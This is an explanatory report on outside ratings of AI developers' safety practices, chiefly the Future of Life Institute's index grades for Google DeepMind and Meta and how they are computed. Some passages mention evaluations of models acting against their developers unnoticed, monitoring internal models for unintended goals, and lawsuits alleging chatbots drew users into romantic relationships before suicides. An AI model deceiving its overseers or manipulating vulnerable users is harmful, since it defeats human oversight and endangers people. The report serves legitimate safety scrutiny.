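# Independent ratings of the safety practices of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

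## What are AI safety ratings, and who issues them?

An AI safety rating is a public grade that an outside group gives an AI developer for how it handles the risks of its systems. Non-profits, university researchers and at least one individual have issued such grades since 2023, some as letters and some as percentages. One group grades a company's conduct as a whole, while another grades a single policy document. Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and Meta (the owner of Facebook) appear on all the main scorecards. Microsoft and Amazon appear less often, although both develop advanced models and have published safety policies for them.

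Outsiders rate AI companies' safety practices because most of these practices are voluntary and the companies themselves supply most of the information about them. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said "We can't let them grade their own homework" in endorsing the ratings that SaferAI, a French non-profit, first issued in October 2024. California's governor had just vetoed a bill to regulate AI developers, and SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said the ratings would "fill a hole" until governments made such assessments themselves (Chow, 2024, *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, Time).

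Lawmakers have since filled part of that gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), SaferAI's account of its later ratings, describes two sets of rules. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must give their safety policies to the EU's AI Office, and the policies must meet certain criteria. A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish such policies and provides for fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own, though it remains unclear what would count as a violation. Companies still write their own policies under both sets of rules, which leaves outsiders plenty to judge. Axios judged in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (July 2026) that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had put anything durable in its place.

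### What the raters read

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its most capable models. These risks are mainly help with chemical or biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of human control over an AI system. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sets the threshold for a catastrophe at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, but acknowledges that this is somewhat arbitrary.

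In a typical safety framework, the company first names the ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe. It then chooses tests for the abilities this would require and decides which results would be alarming. For each level of ability, it lists the safeguards it will put in place, usually with a "red line" beyond which it will stop and reassess. Finally, it explains who will check that all this happens. No universal standard for acceptable risk exists, so each developer picks its own, which is a large part of why outsiders want to grade these frameworks.

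Google DeepMind builds its Frontier Safety Framework around "Critical Capability Levels", the levels of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes countermeasures. This description comes from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares AI companies' safety frameworks as of December 2025. METR is a research organisation that helped to popularise the idea of such frameworks.

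Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. Microsoft sorts the results into four levels, from low to critical. A model reaches "high" for weapons if, among other things, it gives a person with a general scientific education meaningful help in developing and delivering a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat.

Companies usually report such tests in a model card (also called a system card), which they publish with a model to describe its tests and limits. Unlike a framework, which contains promises about future models, a card records what the company did with one particular model. Raters notice when cards are missing. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, took points off Amazon partly because its safety policy did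 not mention model cards.

A pause commitment is a company's pledge to stop developing or deploying a model if it cannot keep the risks acceptable. In the framework that METR excerpted in December 2025, Meta promised that if a model reached its critical risk threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". METR found conditions for halting deployment in all four companies' frameworks, and conditions for halting development in all but Amazon's. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) listed Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that had weakened or voided their promises to pause unilaterally.

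Many of the frameworks exist because of the Seoul commitments, voluntary pledges that sixteen AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and that four more have since joined. Among other things, the signatories agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon followed later, so all four have a framework that can be graded. METR counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025. Stelling and colleagues name six signatories that had not kept the promise to publish one, including the French company Mistral and China's Zhipu AI.

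### The raters

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, especially AI. Its AI Safety Index (the Index) is the broadest of the ratings. FLI's staff gather evidence on each company, and a panel of independent experts, seven in the latest edition, uses it to assign letter grades.

SaferAI works on risk management for AI. It first rated companies on everything they had published, and later rated only their safety frameworks. It scores each framework against criteria adapted from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

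AI Lab Watch is a website by one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, who scores companies on what they do to avert catastrophic risks from advanced AI. He last updated it in September 2025.

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, published the rapid review by Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues. Fifteen researchers took part in the review, which scored six companies once, in 2023.

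Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which is based at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which a company builds its products.) *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a company discloses about its main model, from the training data to the effects of its use. Only some of the indicators concern safety, such as whether the company discloses its risk evaluations and its measures to prevent theft of the model.

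These groups know each other's work and borrow from it. Stein-Perlman co-wrote the 2023 review. For the safety frameworks section of the Index, FLI uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on evidence SaferAI supplied, though FLI's own panel does the scoring. FLI also uses AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research. Agreement between two of the ratings is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if the groups had worked independently.

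The table sets out what each group judges and which of the four companies it has covered.

| Rating | What it judges | Scale | Which of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid review, 2023 (Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues) | Written safety policies, against 42 practices that the UK government recommended | 0–100%, with letters A to F | All four |
| SaferAI's first ratings, October 2024 (Chow) | Risk management, from all public documents | 0 to 5 | Google DeepMind, Meta |
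| SaferAI's framework ratings, December 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) | Published safety frameworks only, on 65 criteria | 0–100% | All four |
| AI Lab Watch, to September 2025 | Efforts to avert catastrophic risks | Percentage | At least Google DeepMind and Meta |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, December 2025 (Wan and colleagues) | Disclosure about a company's main model, on 100 indicators | 0 to 100 points | Amazon, Google, Meta |
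| AI Safety Index, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) | Safety practice as a whole, on 37 indicators in six domains | A+ to F | Google DeepMind, Meta |

Only the 2023 review and SaferAI's framework ratings compare all four companies on one scale. The review predates every framework the four have published, and SaferAI's ratings are based on one document per company. The broadest rating leaves out Microsoft and Amazon.

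### Timeline

- October and November 2023: On 27 October, just before the UK's AI Safety Summit, the British government published its 42 recommended practices, and six companies released their safety policies at its request. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues scored the policies against the practices. The first Foundation Model Transparency Index, covering ten companies, also appeared that October.
- May 2024: Companies made the Seoul commitments. The second Transparency Index came out in the same month.
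- October 2024: SaferAI published its first ratings, of six companies. Nobody did better than 2.2 out of 5.
- December 2024: FLI published the first Index, also of six companies. (Future of Life Institute's own list of past editions dates it to November.)
- July 2025: The second Index and SaferAI's second ratings came out together, and MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) covered both on 17 July. SaferAI had by now moved to 65 criteria and a percentage scale, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) noted.
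- December 2025: FLI published the third Index, which graded eight companies according to Fortune (2025). Stelling and colleagues set out SaferAI's method and results for twelve companies, and the third Transparency Index covered thirteen.
- July 2026: FLI published the fourth Index, with nine companies and evidence up to 3 June. SaferAI updated its ratings in the same month.

### The case for grading in public

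Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued for grading AI companies' safety frameworks in 2024, when only four companies had published one. They reasoned that graders could find flaws in these first attempts, much as peer reviewers do in scientific papers. They also expected regulators to need the skill of judging frameworks, which takes time to learn. A regulator might have to check whether a company has adopted a prescribed framework, or whether one the company wrote itself keeps risks acceptable. Later action by the EU and California supports this expectation. Grades could also inform the public, which mostly lacks the expertise to tell a serious framework from "safety washing", the practice of making a framework sound better than it is. Finally, grading could help the industry work out what good practice is.

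The more ambitious claim is that ratings could start a "race to the top", because many AI companies want to look responsible and might improve to avoid a poor grade or to come first. Alaga and colleagues think this is most likely if the grades are public and people regard them as legitimate. Stelling and colleagues add that comparing companies shows what is feasible, since once one company has made a commitment, its rivals can't easily call it impractical. But they also point out that a company that cares about its grade may write strong promises mainly for the sake of its reputation. Companies' written commitments could therefore improve without their conduct improving.

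To make grading possible, Alaga and colleagues proposed a rubric of seven criteria in three groups, with 21 indicators to make the criteria concrete.

An effective framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it. The criteria for effectiveness are credibility (how good the evidence is that the framework would work) and robustness (whether it allows for uncertainty). One indicator of credibility is whether a clear causal path leads from the company's tests and safeguards to lower risk. A framework gets no credit for effectiveness just for matching the rest of the industry. The paper leaves open the possibility that the ideal framework might forbid training any frontier model until someone can formally verify that it is safe.

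Adherence measures whether the company will follow the framework. Graders look at feasibility (how hard the commitments are to meet), compliance (how likely the company is to meet them) and empowerment (whether the people in charge of the framework have the power to carry it out). A framework that promises little is easier to follow, so it can score well on these criteria but poorly on credibility. A single overall grade would hide that trade-off, but the rubric grades each criterion separately.

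Assurance is whether third parties can vouch for all of this. Its criteria are transparency (whether outsiders can understand the commitments and the reasons for them) and external scrutiny (whether third parties examine the framework).

Each criterion gets one of six grades, from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). The grade depends on how fully the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement it leaves, and whether the effort is in proportion to the stakes. The paper grades no real company, and its sample table uses imaginary frameworks. It acknowledges several weaknesses in the scheme. Many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively, neighbouring grades may be hard to tell apart, all seven criteria count equally though they are unlikely to matter equally, and a bad grade does not tell a company what to write instead. SaferAI's later method addresses the last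 two weaknesses by weighting its 65 criteria and giving every company specific suggestions on each one.

Alaga and colleagues suggested three ways to apply the rubric. Outside researchers could fill in a survey. They could hold a Delphi study, in which graders score a framework, discuss their reasons in a workshop, then revise their scores. Or a third party could carry out an audit with access to confidential information and key staff. None of the ratings in the table is an audit. The raters work from published documents and, in some cases, from what companies choose to tell them. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

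## How does the AI Safety Index arrive at a letter grade?

A grade in the Index is an average of expert opinions. For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) chose nine companies, mainly for how capable their models are. Each of the seven reviewers gave every company a letter grade in each domain within their expertise. FLI averaged the letters within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score. Reviewers had no formula for turning the evidence into a letter, so most of the judgement happens at that step.

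### Gathering the evidence

FLI took most of its evidence from model cards, research papers, policies and blog posts that the companies published, and from their leaders' interviews and testimony. Its staff added results from outside safety tests, news reports and assessments by other research groups. They preferred a company's own documents to second-hand accounts, but used investigative journalism to learn about practices that companies had not disclosed.

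To fill some of the gaps, FLI emailed the companies a survey on 20 April, with 35 questions by its own count. Almost half are about how employees can report safety concerns and how whistleblowers are protected. The rest cover outside testing before a model's release, the company's internal use of its models, and its safety practices, frameworks and teams. For 2026, FLI revised two questions to find out whether outside testers have financial, governance or commercial ties to the company. Google DeepMind told FLI that it pays its outside testers but that payment does not depend on their conclusions. It also said no tester had continuous access to a model for more than three weeks. Five of the nine companies answered the survey, including Google DeepMind and Meta.

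Staff then arranged this material in grading sheets, one for each domain. For every indicator, they wrote a definition, a reason for including it, and the findings for each company. They also summarised relevant laws as background, but FLI left reviewers free to apply their own standards. The indicator for independent review of safety evaluations, for example, included a summary of an Illinois law that will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The entry for all nine companies on that indicator was "Not Mentioned".

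### The six domains

Risk Assessment has six indicators, which cover the tests a company has run on its current flagship model. One is whether the company tested for dangerous capabilities in areas such as biological weapons and hacking. Another is elicitation, the effort to draw out everything a model can do, for instance by giving it software tools or testing a version that does not refuse harmful requests. A third is whether the company ran human uplift trials, which compare how well people do at a dangerous task with and without the model's help.

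The Current Harms domain has nine indicators and deals with results. Four are scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing companies' models. Stanford's AIR-Bench, for example, uses 5,694 tests in 314 risk categories to measure how often a model refuses inappropriate requests. Another indicator is watermarking, which means marking AI-made text and images so that people can detect them. The two indicators FLI added in 2026, on safety incidents and military use, are also in this domain.

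Safety Frameworks has only four indicators, which FLI takes from SaferAI: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. For risk analysis and evaluation, reviewers check whether a company has turned a general statement about acceptable risk into a measurable threshold that triggers a specific response. For risk governance, they check who is responsible for each risk and whether anyone independent oversees the work.

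Existential Safety also has four indicators and covers how a company is preparing for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Reviewers consider whether the company has published a credible strategy for keeping such systems under control, and whether it monitors the models its own staff use in case one starts pursuing goals its developers did not intend. They also consider the company's safety research and the funding, mentoring and model access it gives to outside researchers.

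Governance and Accountability has four indicators. One is whether the company's legal structure includes any enforceable commitment to put safety ahead of profit. The other three concern whistleblowing: whether the policy is public, how good it is, and how the company has treated employees who spoke up.

Information Sharing has ten indicators, more than any other domain. One is whether the company publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives a model before a user types anything. Several record whether it has joined voluntary schemes such as the EU's Code of Practice and the Seoul commitments. Two involve the Future of Life Institute (FLI) itself. They record whether the company answered FLI's survey and whether it endorsed FLI's October 2025 statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable.

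Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, however many indicators it has. Reviewers can weight the indicators within a domain as they choose. If they weighted them equally, each indicator in Safety Frameworks would count for about 4% of the overall score, and each one in Information Sharing for less than 2%.

### From evidence to letters

The panel consists of machine-learning professors and AI governance specialists, whom FLI chose for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. The panelists received the grading sheets on 3 June. Each could give any grade from A+ to F and add comments to explain it.

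The sheets include a one-line description of each main letter grade. In Risk Assessment, an A means comprehensive, state-of-the-art evaluations with strong independent review and no potential for serious harm. A C means that assessments are partial, with little outside input, and serious harms are "mostly controlled". An F means no credible assessment. These standards are absolute, so in principle all the companies could get an A or all could fail.

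FLI doesn't set how much each indicator counts within a domain, so two reviewers who agree on all the facts can still give different grades. One might give the most weight to independent testing, for example, and the other to uplift trials. Reviewers also have to decide how to treat missing evidence. In Current Harms, all four benchmark indicators were marked "Not available" for Meta's flagship model, Muse Spark, which left reviewers five indicators on which to judge Meta.

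The Future of Life Institute (FLI) averages the reviewers' letter grades using the American grade-point scale, on which an A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3, and so on down to 0 for an F. In the July 2025 edition, FLI published a score for each domain as well as a letter. Google DeepMind scored 0.77 for Existential Safety. Three reviewers who gave it an F, a D and a D+ would produce that score (0 + 1.0 + 1.3, divided by three), but so would two who gave it an F and one who gave it a C+. Readers can't tell from the average whether the panel roughly agreed or was badly split, because FLI keeps individual grades confidential.

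A domain grade can reflect the opinions of only a few reviewers. The Future of Life Institute required at least three reviewers per domain for the December 2025 index, but did not repeat this rule when it described its 2026 method.

### A worked example: Google DeepMind and Meta

In the 2026 edition, FLI published an overall score for each company but only letter grades for the domains. The table converts the two companies' letter grades back into points and averages them.

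| Domain | Google DeepMind | Points | Meta | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | C+ | 2.3 | D+ | 1.3 |
| Current Harms | C | 2.0 | D- | 0.7 |
| Safety Frameworks | C | 2.0 | C- | 1.7 |
| Existential Safety | D | 1.0 | F | 0 |
| Governance and Accountability | C- | 1.7 | D+ | 1.3 |
| Information Sharing | B- | 2.7 | D+ | 1.3 |
| Average of the letters | | 1.95 | | 1.05 |
| FLI's published result | C | 2.01 | D+ | 1.32 |

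Both averages are lower than the published scores, Google DeepMind's by 0.06 and Meta's by 0.27, probably because FLI rounds down. A score of 1.65, for example, would become a D+ (1.3) even though it is much closer to a C- (1.7). FLI does not state a rounding rule, so this is an inference, but the evidence for it is strong.

The Future of Life Institute appears to round scores down to a letter grade. It calls the point values for each letter "grade boundaries", and the July 2025 domain scores are consistent with rounding down. OpenAI scored 0.67 for Existential Safety that month and got an F, although a D- is worth 0.7. In 2026, xAI scored 0.65 overall and also got an F. Rounding to the nearest letter would have given both companies a D-.

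Meta's result also rules out rounding to the nearest letter. Under that rule, the highest possible score is 1.5 for a D+, 1.85 for a C-, 0.85 for a D- and 0.35 for an F. Even if all six of Meta's domain scores were at these maximums, they would average only 1.26, below the published 1.32. If scores are rounded down, 1.32 is well within the possible range.

The domain letters understate both companies' scores, and Meta's more than Google DeepMind's. Averaging the letters puts Google DeepMind 0.90 points ahead of Meta, but the gap between the published scores is 0.69. Rounding those averages down again would also give the wrong overall grades, a C- for Google DeepMind and a D for Meta.

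An F covers the widest range of scores, from 0 to just under 0.7. In July 2025, Meta scored 0.33 for Existential Safety and the Chinese developer DeepSeek scored 0, and both received an F. Companies that share a higher grade can differ too. In the 2026 Risk Assessment domain, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (the developer of Claude) all have a C+, but FLI writes that OpenAI leads the domain and that Google DeepMind is slightly behind because its model cards are less detailed. FLI did not publish the domain scores, so readers can't tell how far behind it is.

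Rounding can also make a small difference look large. Between December 2025 and July 2026, OpenAI's overall score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, which lowered its grade from a C+ to a C. Google DeepMind's score fell more, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade stayed at C.

Google DeepMind scored only 0.01 above the cutoff for a C, and Meta only 0.02 above the cutoff for a D+. In a domain graded by six reviewers, if one had marked either company a full letter lower, its overall score would have dropped by almost 0.03, enough to lower its letter grade. The overall score is a better guide than the letter, but a gap of a few hundredths means little, even if it changes the letter.

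### What has changed between editions

The Future of Life Institute says it keeps the Index's indicators largely stable so that the Index can track companies over time, but the last three editions differ in several ways.

| | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Companies | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Reviewers | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Google DeepMind answered the survey | No | Yes | Yes |
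| Meta answered the survey | No | No | Yes |

For the December 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) dropped two tests of how well models resist attack, one from a British government institute and one from the technology company Cisco. Both were one-off exercises that FLI could not repeat on newer models. It replaced them with a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. It also gave Information Sharing three new indicators on voluntary commitments and moved the indicator on lobbying and AI regulation there from Governance and Accountability.

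That last change can shift a company's domain grades even if its conduct stays the same. In July 2025, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute lowered the Governance grades of Google DeepMind and Meta for lobbying against AI safety laws. In the next edition, both companies rose in Governance (Google DeepMind from D to C-, Meta from D- to D) and fell in Information Sharing (Google DeepMind from B to C, Meta from D to D-). Moving the indicator would tend to produce this pattern on its own, but it is probably not the whole explanation, because Google DeepMind had also shared details of its whistleblowing policy in the meantime, which reviewers welcomed.

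In 2026, FLI added two indicators to Current Harms and kept the existing 35. The first covers publicly reported incidents in which a company's AI products caused or could have caused serious harm, and how the company responded. The second covers the AI a company supplies for military use, and the policies and safeguards that govern it. Reviewers explicitly weighed military use only in Anthropic's case, so the incidents probably mattered more for Google DeepMind and Meta.

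Meta's grade for Current Harms fell from D+ to D- between these two editions, while Google DeepMind's stayed at C. Meta's grade may have fallen partly because reviewers considered a wider range of evidence. FLI writes that real-world harms pulled down the grades of companies whose models did well on benchmarks. Some of these harms are not new. Google's entry includes a 2024 lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager who had used a chatbot made by Character.AI, a company with close ties to Google. Reviewers had such harms in mind before the indicator existed, since FLI's December 2025 recommendations suggested that Google DeepMind consider distancing itself from Character.AI.

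The panel has changed as well. Yoshua Bengio served on the first panel but stepped back before the July 2025 edition for lack of time. Four reviewers, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, have served on all three panels since then. Two people left after December 2025, and Robert Trager of the University of Oxford joined. Reviewers grade only some of the domains, so in a domain with three graders, a single departure would remove or replace a third of the opinions.

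Answering the survey gives reviewers evidence they would not otherwise have, and it earns a company credit in Information Sharing. Meta's answers in 2026 may therefore have raised its grades by revealing practices that already existed. Such a rise would mean that Meta has become more open, but not necessarily more careful.

The December 2025 and July 2026 editions are the easiest to compare because they share 35 indicators and six reviewers. Comparisons with the July 2025 edition are less reliable, especially within Governance and Information Sharing. The first edition is even harder to compare because the Future of Life Institute revised the indicators and shortened the survey afterward.

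### Inconsistencies in the 2026 report

Some grades in FLI's 2026 report are inconsistent. OpenAI has a C in the grade table, marked as down from a C+, but a C+ in the text. The C is almost certainly right, since OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 required for a C+. FLI also writes that no company exceeds a C- on Existential Safety, which suggests that at least one company got a C-, but the best grade for that category in the table is a D+.

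FLI also made two counting errors. It refers to eight companies immediately before listing nine, and it says the survey has 35 questions, although the four section headings add up to 34 (16 on whistleblowing, six on external testing, three on internal deployment and nine on safety practices). In the previous edition, FLI wrote that it had kept 32 of 34 earlier indicators, but the July 2025 edition had 33. None of these errors affects the grades of Google DeepMind or Meta.

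FLI's summary of companies' progress conflicts with its grading sheet on two points about Meta. In the summary, FLI credits Meta with a bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws) that covers catastrophic risks, but in the grading sheet it describes the scheme for Meta AI as restricted to privacy and security issues. FLI also writes that only OpenAI disclosed how its external testing relates to the internal use of its models, but the grading sheet records that Meta's external tests finished before broad internal deployment. Reviewers had the grading sheets, so errors in the summary would probably not have changed Meta's grades. The sheets are the safer source for details about a particular company.

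## What grades has the Index given Google DeepMind and Meta, and why?

Google DeepMind has never received more than a C overall in the Index, and Meta has never received more than a D+. But no company has received more than a C+, so Google DeepMind is closer to the highest-rated companies than its grade suggests.

| Edition | Google DeepMind | Meta | Highest-scoring company |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | D+ (1.55) | F | Anthropic, C |
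| July 2025 | C- (1.76) | D (1.06) | Anthropic, C+ (2.64) |
| December 2025 | C (2.08) | D (1.10) | Anthropic, C+ (2.67) |
| July 2026 | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | Anthropic, C+ (2.66) |

Google DeepMind came third in each of the last three editions, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta came fifth of seven companies in July 2025, sixth of eight in December 2025 and fourth of nine in July 2026. The next table gives their domain grades in those editions.

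| Domain | Google DeepMind: July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 | Meta: July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | C- | C+ | C+ | D | D | D+ |
| Current Harms | C+ | C | C | D+ | D+ | D- |
| Safety Frameworks | D+ | C+ | C | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Existential Safety | D- | D | D | F | F | F |
| Governance and Accountability | D | C- | C- | D- | D | D+ |
| Information Sharing | B | C | B- | D | D- | D+ |

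Google DeepMind's overall score fell by 0.07 between December 2025 and July 2026, although its letter grades improved slightly on balance. Its grade rose two steps in Information Sharing, fell one step in Safety Frameworks and stayed the same in every other domain. If FLI rounds scores down, as it appears to, the drop in Safety Frameworks is too small to explain the lower overall score, so Google DeepMind's scores must also have fallen in domains where its letter grade did not change.

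FLI explains the 2026 grades with short excerpts from the reviewers' comments. Many of these excerpts give a single reviewer's opinion, so the grading sheets are a useful check on them.

### Risk Assessment

Google DeepMind earned its C+ with a broad set of tests of whether its flagship model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hack computer systems, speed up AI research, manipulate people, or act against its developers without their noticing. The model reached the company's alert threshold for hacking, an early warning set slightly below a Critical Capability Level, but stayed under the alert threshold in every other area. In a manipulation study with human participants, Gemini changed people's beliefs more effectively than a method without AI, but no more effectively than the previous Gemini model.

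The company reported less thoroughly on how it ran the tests. In the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, it described only one elicitation technique, a mode in which the model spends longer on a problem, and referred readers to a report on the older Gemini 3 Pro for more detail. FLI also lists no Google DeepMind tests on a "helpful-only" model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI reported such tests. In July 2025, FLI had advised Google DeepMind to publish results for models without safety guardrails, since these come closer to showing what a model can do.

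One reviewer objected that Google DeepMind has "no formal audit" of its evaluations. None of the nine companies has one, which helps explain why no company got a B, but not why Google DeepMind scored higher or lower than the others. The lack of human uplift trials has a similar effect, since no company ran one on its flagship model. An outside laboratory had earlier tested whether several models, including the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped novices with laboratory work relevant to biological weapons, compared with a control group that had only the internet.

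Meta's D+ is harder to explain. Its report on Muse Spark covers weapons, hacking and loss of control in detail. Meta could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would substantially help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, so it rated this risk "high". It then judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower", the level at which its framework allows release. Eight outside organisations took part in testing or advised on it. Meta gave outside testers a helpful-only model, whereas Google DeepMind offered at most a model with its safety filters switched off.

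Reviewers credited Meta with more internal and external testing than before, but faulted it for not testing for manipulation. Meta also did not say whether its testers had financial ties to the company. This matters for at least one of them, Scale AI, which tested how well the model resisted harmful requests and which FLI calls "Meta-backed" elsewhere in the grading sheets.

Bug bounties may have helped Meta's grade, since FLI names them as one of the company's two areas of progress because it says they cover catastrophic risks. However, the scheme FLI describes in the grading sheet pays only for privacy and security flaws, such as a way to extract training data, with rewards of $500 to $30,000. Meta had not updated the scheme since releasing Muse Spark. Google's scheme pays up to $20,000 and reserves its highest rewards for "rogue actions" by its main products. The evidence for Meta and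 Google DeepMind still looks more similar than their grades, which are three steps apart, and the published comments explain only part of that gap.

### Current Harms

Watermarking is Google DeepMind's clearest strength in this domain. Its SynthID system adds a hidden pattern to images, and to text by influencing which words the model chooses. FLI found no other company outside China that watermarks text. Chinese law requires companies to label AI-generated content. The benefit to the public is still limited, because only approved journalists, media professionals and researchers can use Google's detection tool. Meta puts visible labels and invisible watermarks on realistic images made with Meta AI, but FLI found no watermark in its AI-generated text.

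Gemini did worse on the safety benchmarks. On the set from the Center for AI Safety, where lower scores are better, it scored 57.7, compared with 34.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Only the models from DeepSeek and Mistral did worse. One part of the set tests whether a model refuses dangerous questions about viruses. Gemini scored 99.5 on that part, which appears to mean that it answered nearly all of them.

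Two of the other averages that FLI gave reviewers for Gemini look wrong. Its average on AIR-Bench, the test of refusals, is 0.77, but its scores in the four categories range from 0.81 to 0.85, so the average should fall within that range. Its average of 0.87 on Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark leaves out a zero on a test for social bias, which would lower the average to 0.70. Gemini may have scored zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, since the test requires an exact match. Reviewers who relied on these averages would have underrated Gemini on AIR-Bench and perhaps overrated it on HELM Safety.

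Lawsuits lowered the company's grade. In 2026, Google and Character.AI settled the case over the teenager's suicide along with four similar ones. Google says that Character.AI is a separate company that designed and managed its own models. In another case, a father claims that Gemini drove his 36-year-old son to suicide in October 2025 after building a romantic relationship with him. Google replied that Gemini had made clear it was an AI and had referred the man to a crisis hotline many times. Google is more closely linked to this case than to the Character.AI cases, but no court had decided it when FLI gathered its evidence.

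The evidence on child safety is much worse for Meta. A New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children, and ordered it to pay $375 million. Court filings in the same case alleged that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had approved letting minors use AI companions for romantic and sexual conversations, despite warnings from his staff. A Meta spokesperson called this a "flawed and inaccurate picture" based on selected documents.

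One reviewer called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited the jury's $375 million verdict. As FLI reports it, however, the verdict concerns Meta's platforms in general. Before the trial, Meta had asked the judge to exclude any mention of AI chatbots, and FLI does not say how much the chatbots contributed to the verdict. Counting the full amount against Meta's AI models would penalise the company partly for how it runs its social networks.

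Meta's decision to keep the weights of Muse Spark private should have counted in its favour. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can remove its safeguards. Meta had released the weights of its earlier Llama models, and in December 2025 FLI advised it to be more cautious about releasing weights. But reviewers received conflicting information. The entry on fine-tuning describes Muse Spark's weights as protected, while the entry on privacy indicates that Meta's best model is available for private hosting, which requires the weights.

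### Safety Frameworks

Google DeepMind updated its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026 but fell from a C+ to a C. FLI praises the new version for covering manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) and the company's internal use of its models. The company also added a lower tier of thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for significant but not severe harm. Reviewers liked how the company matches its protections against theft to the security levels developed by RAND, an American research institute.

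Their main complaint about Google DeepMind is what one reviewer called "a lack of clear decision-making authority". FLI writes that it remains unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives, and recommends that the company appoint an executive risk officer and arrange an independent audit. The thresholds are also all qualitative. The company doesn't say which test result would show that a model had reached a Critical Capability Level, so an outsider couldn't easily tell whether the company had missed or ignored a model reaching one.

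Meta rose from a D+ to a C- after replacing its framework in April 2026, and reviewers singled out its "strong threat modeling". Threat modeling means working out step by step how a model could contribute to a disaster. Meta holds workshops with outside experts to identify possible catastrophes, describes the scenarios that could lead to each one, and designs tests for them. It also compares each new model with a "reference class" of similar models throughout development to anticipate risks before the model is finished.

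Meta only considers outcomes that meet four conditions, which may be what one reviewer meant by saying that the framework "narrows what counts as in-scope risk". There must be a plausible path to the outcome, and its effects must be catastrophic. It must also be "net-new", meaning that nobody could bring it about in the same way without general-purpose AI. The fourth condition is that it must do its damage immediately, with no feasible remedy, so a harm that built up gradually could be excluded even if it killed many people.

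Reviewers were most concerned about chemical and biological weapons. Meta explains how a model's results on simple hacking challenges determine whether it needs harder tests, but it discloses no benchmarks or performance thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It commits only to using a mix of automated tests, red-teaming (attempts by experts to provoke dangerous behaviour) and human studies. Muse Spark reached Meta's "high" level in this area, so outsiders can't check Meta's most serious finding about the model. Reviewers also noted that Meta's board has no power over deployment decisions.

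### The charge that both companies weakened their pause commitments

FLI says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided promises to pause on their own if a model approached a red line. The panel considered this the most troubling finding in the 2026 edition. One reviewer thought that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had "backslided". The broader objection is that developers no longer feel bound to apply their rules strictly when competitors don't have similar ones.

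The timing is consistent with the charge, since both companies' frameworks still had conditions for halting development and deployment when METR compared them in December 2025. Both issued new versions in April 2026, before the panel began grading.

The wording is less conclusive. Meta earlier promised to stop developing models that reached its critical risk threshold, and the new version, as FLI describes it, still has a critical tier. A model belongs there if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, or if deploying it could uniquely enable one and Meta could not mitigate that risk in the planned deployment. Any weakening must therefore be in what Meta promises to do once a model reaches this tier. Google DeepMind has likewise kept its Critical Capability Levels and supplements them with a "safety case", a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

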